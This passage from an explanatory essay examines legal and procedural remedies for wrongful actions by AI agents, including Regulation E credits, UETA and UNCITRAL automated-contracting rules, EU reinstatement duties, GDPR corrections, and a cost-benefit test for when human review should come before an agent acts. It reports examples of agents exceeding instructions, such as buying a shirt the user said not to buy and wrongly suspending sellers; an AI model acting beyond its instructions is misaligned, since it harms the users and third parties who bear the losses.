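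For payments from bank accounts, Regulation E combines quick restoration of the money with a later decision on the dispute. A bank normally has 10 business days to investigate an alleged error, but it can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 in some cases, if it provisionally credits the customer with the disputed amount. It may hold back up to $50 of the credit if it has reason to believe the payment was unauthorised. The customer can spend the credit while the investigation continues, and the bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised.

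If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back. It must explain its findings in writing and tell the customer that she can request the documents it relied on. For five business days after it notifies her, it must also honour certain payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees. Customers may not receive these protections in practice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* warns banks against demanding a notarised affidavit or police report, and against failing to give the provisional credit.

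The rules fit AI agents less well. US federal regulations (eCFR) exclude a payment from the definition of an unauthorised transfer if it was made by a person to whom the customer gave her card or login, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that this exclusion covers AI agents even when they exceed their instructions. A customer could try to argue that it doesn't apply because an agent is not a "person".

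Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through her account, the agent's provider has her instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task she gave. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same gap for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

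The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require some agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the final payment.

#### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has enacted, contains a rule on mistakes in automated transactions. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one state's version. Under section 10 of the model law, a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can escape its effect if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. When she learns of the error, she must:

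1. promptly tell the other party about it and say that she did not intend to be bound;
2. take reasonable steps to return or destroy what she received, as the other party instructs;
3. not have used or benefited from what she received.

A customer who types 10 instead of 1 could use this rule to cancel the order, and the marketplace could not remove that right by contract. But a screen asking the customer to confirm the quantity would remove the protection. The rule also covers only the individual's own mistake. In the seller's case the agent made the mistake, so the seller would have to rely on her contract and other law.

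The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN commission on international trade law adopted in July 2024, addresses the software's mistakes (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user cannot deny responsibility just because the result was unexpected. Under this rule, the marketplace could not disown the cancellations by saying that its agent had behaved strangely, an argument similar to the one Air Canada made about its chatbot. Whether the cancellations broke a contract would still depend on other law.

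Article 8 is optional, and it protects the party whose system acted unexpectedly. The other party may not rely on the action if both of these conditions hold:

1. the system's user "could not reasonably have expected the action";
2. the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the agent sent a customer a refund of $3,000 instead of $30, the marketplace could probably recover the difference. A $35 refund would be harder to recover, because the customer might reasonably think it included postage. The parties can agree to different rules, and the article does not say who has to prove what. The article doesn't help the suspended seller, because she wants to undo the agent's action rather than rely on it.

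#### Reinstatement, corrections and damages

Under the EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users, a platform that revokes a business's suspension must reinstate the business without undue delay. It must also restore access to the data from the business's earlier use of the service, which could include customer records, but it does not have to restore the business's place in search results. A compromise text from the Council of the EU would keep some of the articles that the European Commission wants to repeal, with a review every three years. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had not yet taken a position in late October, so the repeal was not yet law.

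The General Data Protection Regulation gives the blogger a remedy that no rollback could provide. Article 16 lets him demand that the marketplace correct inaccurate personal data about him, even without an account there. Article 19 then requires the marketplace to report the correction to everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Writing to 40 customers is easy. However, the marketplace could argue that it had expressed a suspicion rather than stated a fact, and some customers will never read the correction.

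Damages can cover losses that nothing else repairs, such as the 16 sales that went to other shops. The seller has to show that the marketplace broke a legal duty and that this caused her loss. For $480 in lost sales, hiring a lawyer would probably cost more than she could win.

### When should review come before the action?

The *Mathews* test can help a deployer decide how much review each agent action needs. The loss in the formula should be what the person would still suffer without prior review, including any loss that a later correction cannot repair. Let *A* be the loss from a wrongful action that the marketplace later corrects, *B* the loss from one it never corrects, and *y* the correction yield, or the share that it does correct. The expected loss from one wrongful action is:

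*R* = *yA* + (1 − *y*)*B*

Review before an action is worthwhile if Δ*p* × *R* > *C*, where Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of a wrongful action and *C* includes the reviewer's time and the harm from delaying actions that were right.

The table applies this to four actions, using invented figures. Prior review is assumed to reduce the share of wrongful actions from 10 to 4 per cent, so Δ*p* is 0.06.

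| Action | Loss if corrected later | Loss if never corrected | Share corrected | Benefit of prior review | Cost of prior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a draft listing | $1 | $5 | 90% | $0.08 | $2 |
| Refusing a $50 refund | $5 | $50 | 15% | $2.60 | $2 |
| Suspending an account | $1,000 | $5,000 | 6.7% | $284 | $55 for a one-hour review |
| Publicly accusing someone of fraud | $3,000 | $4,000 | 5% | $237 | $10 |

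Later correction is enough for the draft listing, because the seller can fix it before any customer sees it.

Prior review is narrowly worthwhile for the refund because 85 per cent of wrongly refused customers never get their money, even though the marketplace could always pay them later. If the marketplace made objecting so easy that it corrected 90 per cent of wrongful refusals, the benefit of prior review would fall to $0.57, and later correction would be enough. A deployer therefore needs to know how often errors are corrected before it relies on later correction.

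Waiting matters more for suspensions. If nine in ten suspensions are right and a fraudster takes $50 an hour, a review that takes an hour costs $55, with $10 for the reviewer and $45 for fraud during the wait. Prior review stops being worthwhile when the wait is longer than about six hours. If an employee is on duty, the agent should wait for a decision. If the agent detects the jump at 2 a.m. and nobody starts work until 9, it should pause new sales immediately and leave existing orders alone until someone has reviewed the case.

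The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York officials had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court held that they could suspend him before a hearing, but that the law was unconstitutional because it did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards.

A public accusation needs review before it is published. Even if the marketplace corrected every false one, prior review would still be worth $180 per accusation, because many readers would remember the accusation and miss the correction. Waiting does little harm, since pausing the account already protects buyers. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in liquor shops banning sales to a woman because of her drinking. The US Supreme Court held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing first. *Paul v. Davis* (1976) concerned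 a police flyer that named a man as an "active shoplifter", and the Court ruled that damage to reputation alone does not trigger due process. US due-process law therefore gives less protection than this calculation would justify.

A delay with a right to object can replace full prior review if the affected person learns about the action in time and waiting does little harm. For example, if the marketplace announces the cancellations in advance and 10 per cent of sellers object, an employee reviews only those cases, and the average cost of review falls from $10 to $1 per seller. The delay has to last long enough for people to respond, and few sellers could respond to an hour's notice at 2 a.m.

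The calculation treats $50 as the same loss for every customer, although a poor customer may need the money for food. In 1976, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the *Mathews* test for neglecting the dignity of the person affected. A deployer may therefore owe someone a hearing even when the calculation does not support one.

### Restoring first and deciding afterwards

The marketplace could adapt Regulation E's provisional credit to suspensions:

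1. The agent pauses new sales and payouts but leaves existing orders in place and sends no accusations.
2. The seller immediately receives the reason and a way to object that works without her account.
3. If she objects, the marketplace lets her sell again within a day but holds her earnings.
4. An employee decides the case within 10 business days, and the marketplace has to prove fraud.
5. If she wins, the marketplace releases her earnings, pays for losses that it cannot reverse and reopens similar cases. If she loses, it suspends her again and gives her the reasons and evidence.

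Rollback makes the quick changes in steps 3 and 5, and procedure determines whether they last. The seller keeps most of her customers, and a fraudster gains little from objecting. The marketplace could not simply copy the banks' rules, because a bank can take back a provisional credit more easily than a marketplace can obtain goods that a fraudster never sent. It would have to refund the buyers of those goods from the earnings it held.

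### Conflicts over reliance, abuse, privacy, cost and finality

Reversing an action can harm someone who relied on it in good faith. Suppose the agent cancels an order for an antique lamp by mistake, and the seller then sells the lamp on another site. Restoring the first order would mean taking the lamp from the second buyer. It is usually fairest to let the second buyer keep it and have the marketplace compensate the first. Article 8 of the Model Law supports part of this solution, because it withdraws protection only from someone who knew, or should have known, about the mistake. But money may be a poor substitute for something unique, and a worse one for a cancelled job offer or tenancy. In such cases, there is no general rule for deciding which of two innocent people should bear the loss.

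Easy reversal also attracts false claims. Goodwin warns that a customer who dislikes what her agent bought has an incentive to claim that she never accepted the goods. The merchant usually bears the loss, and a merchant with too many chargebacks (card payments that banks reverse after a dispute) can face penalties or lose its payment processor. PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reports that Shopify began giving merchants more evidence to fight chargebacks on agents' orders in November 2026. Better evidence helps honest merchants, but it could make disputes harder for customers whose agents did exceed their instructions.

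Deployers can reduce abuse by limiting what people can gain from false claims, without making claims harder to file. Holding a suspended seller's earnings does this, though an honest seller may need the money to pay her suppliers. Goodwin does not estimate how common false claims are. Until deployers measure this, they cannot know whether the fraud a strict hold prevents outweighs the hardship it causes.

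The records that settle disputes can also expose private information. To resolve the shirt dispute, someone has to connect the user's identity, her instruction, the agent's actions, the retailer's order and the payment. Fortune's article proposes that the agent's provider convert the request into limits, such as "no purchase", which the user approves and the provider signs. The retailer could then check the limits without reading the conversation, which might reveal that the shirt was for a funeral. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a similar new open standard, which records the terms an agent accepts and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them.

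Sharing only the limits solves most of the problem between companies. But it does not help when the user says the provider misinterpreted her request, because a reviewer then needs to read the original conversation. The provider must therefore keep the conversation until the deadline for disputes has passed, and someone could steal or misuse it in the meantime.

Review may cost so much that automation no longer saves money. Having an employee review all 3,000 suspensions at $10 each would cost the marketplace $30,000. In the example above, the expected benefit is about $850,000, compared with a total cost of $165,000, including fraud during the one-hour reviews. But most of the benefit goes to sellers, while the marketplace pays the reviewers, so a careful deployer could lose business to one that skips review. Compensation for wrongful suspensions would correct this incentive, but only if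 enough sellers claimed it. Regulators could require review instead, but they would have to decide which actions justify it, and the *Mathews* figures are hard to estimate for such new actions.

Some decisions have to become final, because people cannot plan if any payment or sale might be undone years later. US law makes many business payments binding on the customer if the bank follows an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the payment. Consumer rules are more gradual. When someone loses a bank card, her liability depends on when she tells the bank, as described by Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*:

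| When the customer reports the loss | Most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of it | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows an unauthorised payment | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No limit on later payments that an earlier report would have prevented |

The bank must extend these periods for reasons such as a hospital stay. A marketplace could adopt similar deadlines, starting when the seller receives notice. It could also make a transaction final without ending the right to compensation. A customer would then keep the goods she bought elsewhere, and the seller could still claim for the lost sale.

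This still doesn't help people whose problem becomes visible only later. An auditor might compare thousands of suspensions and find a regional bias two years after every deadline has passed. The marketplace could promise to reopen all cases that share a proven fault and to pay money rather than reverse old transactions. It would then have to keep records and set money aside for claims that may never come, and it is not obvious when it should be allowed to stop.
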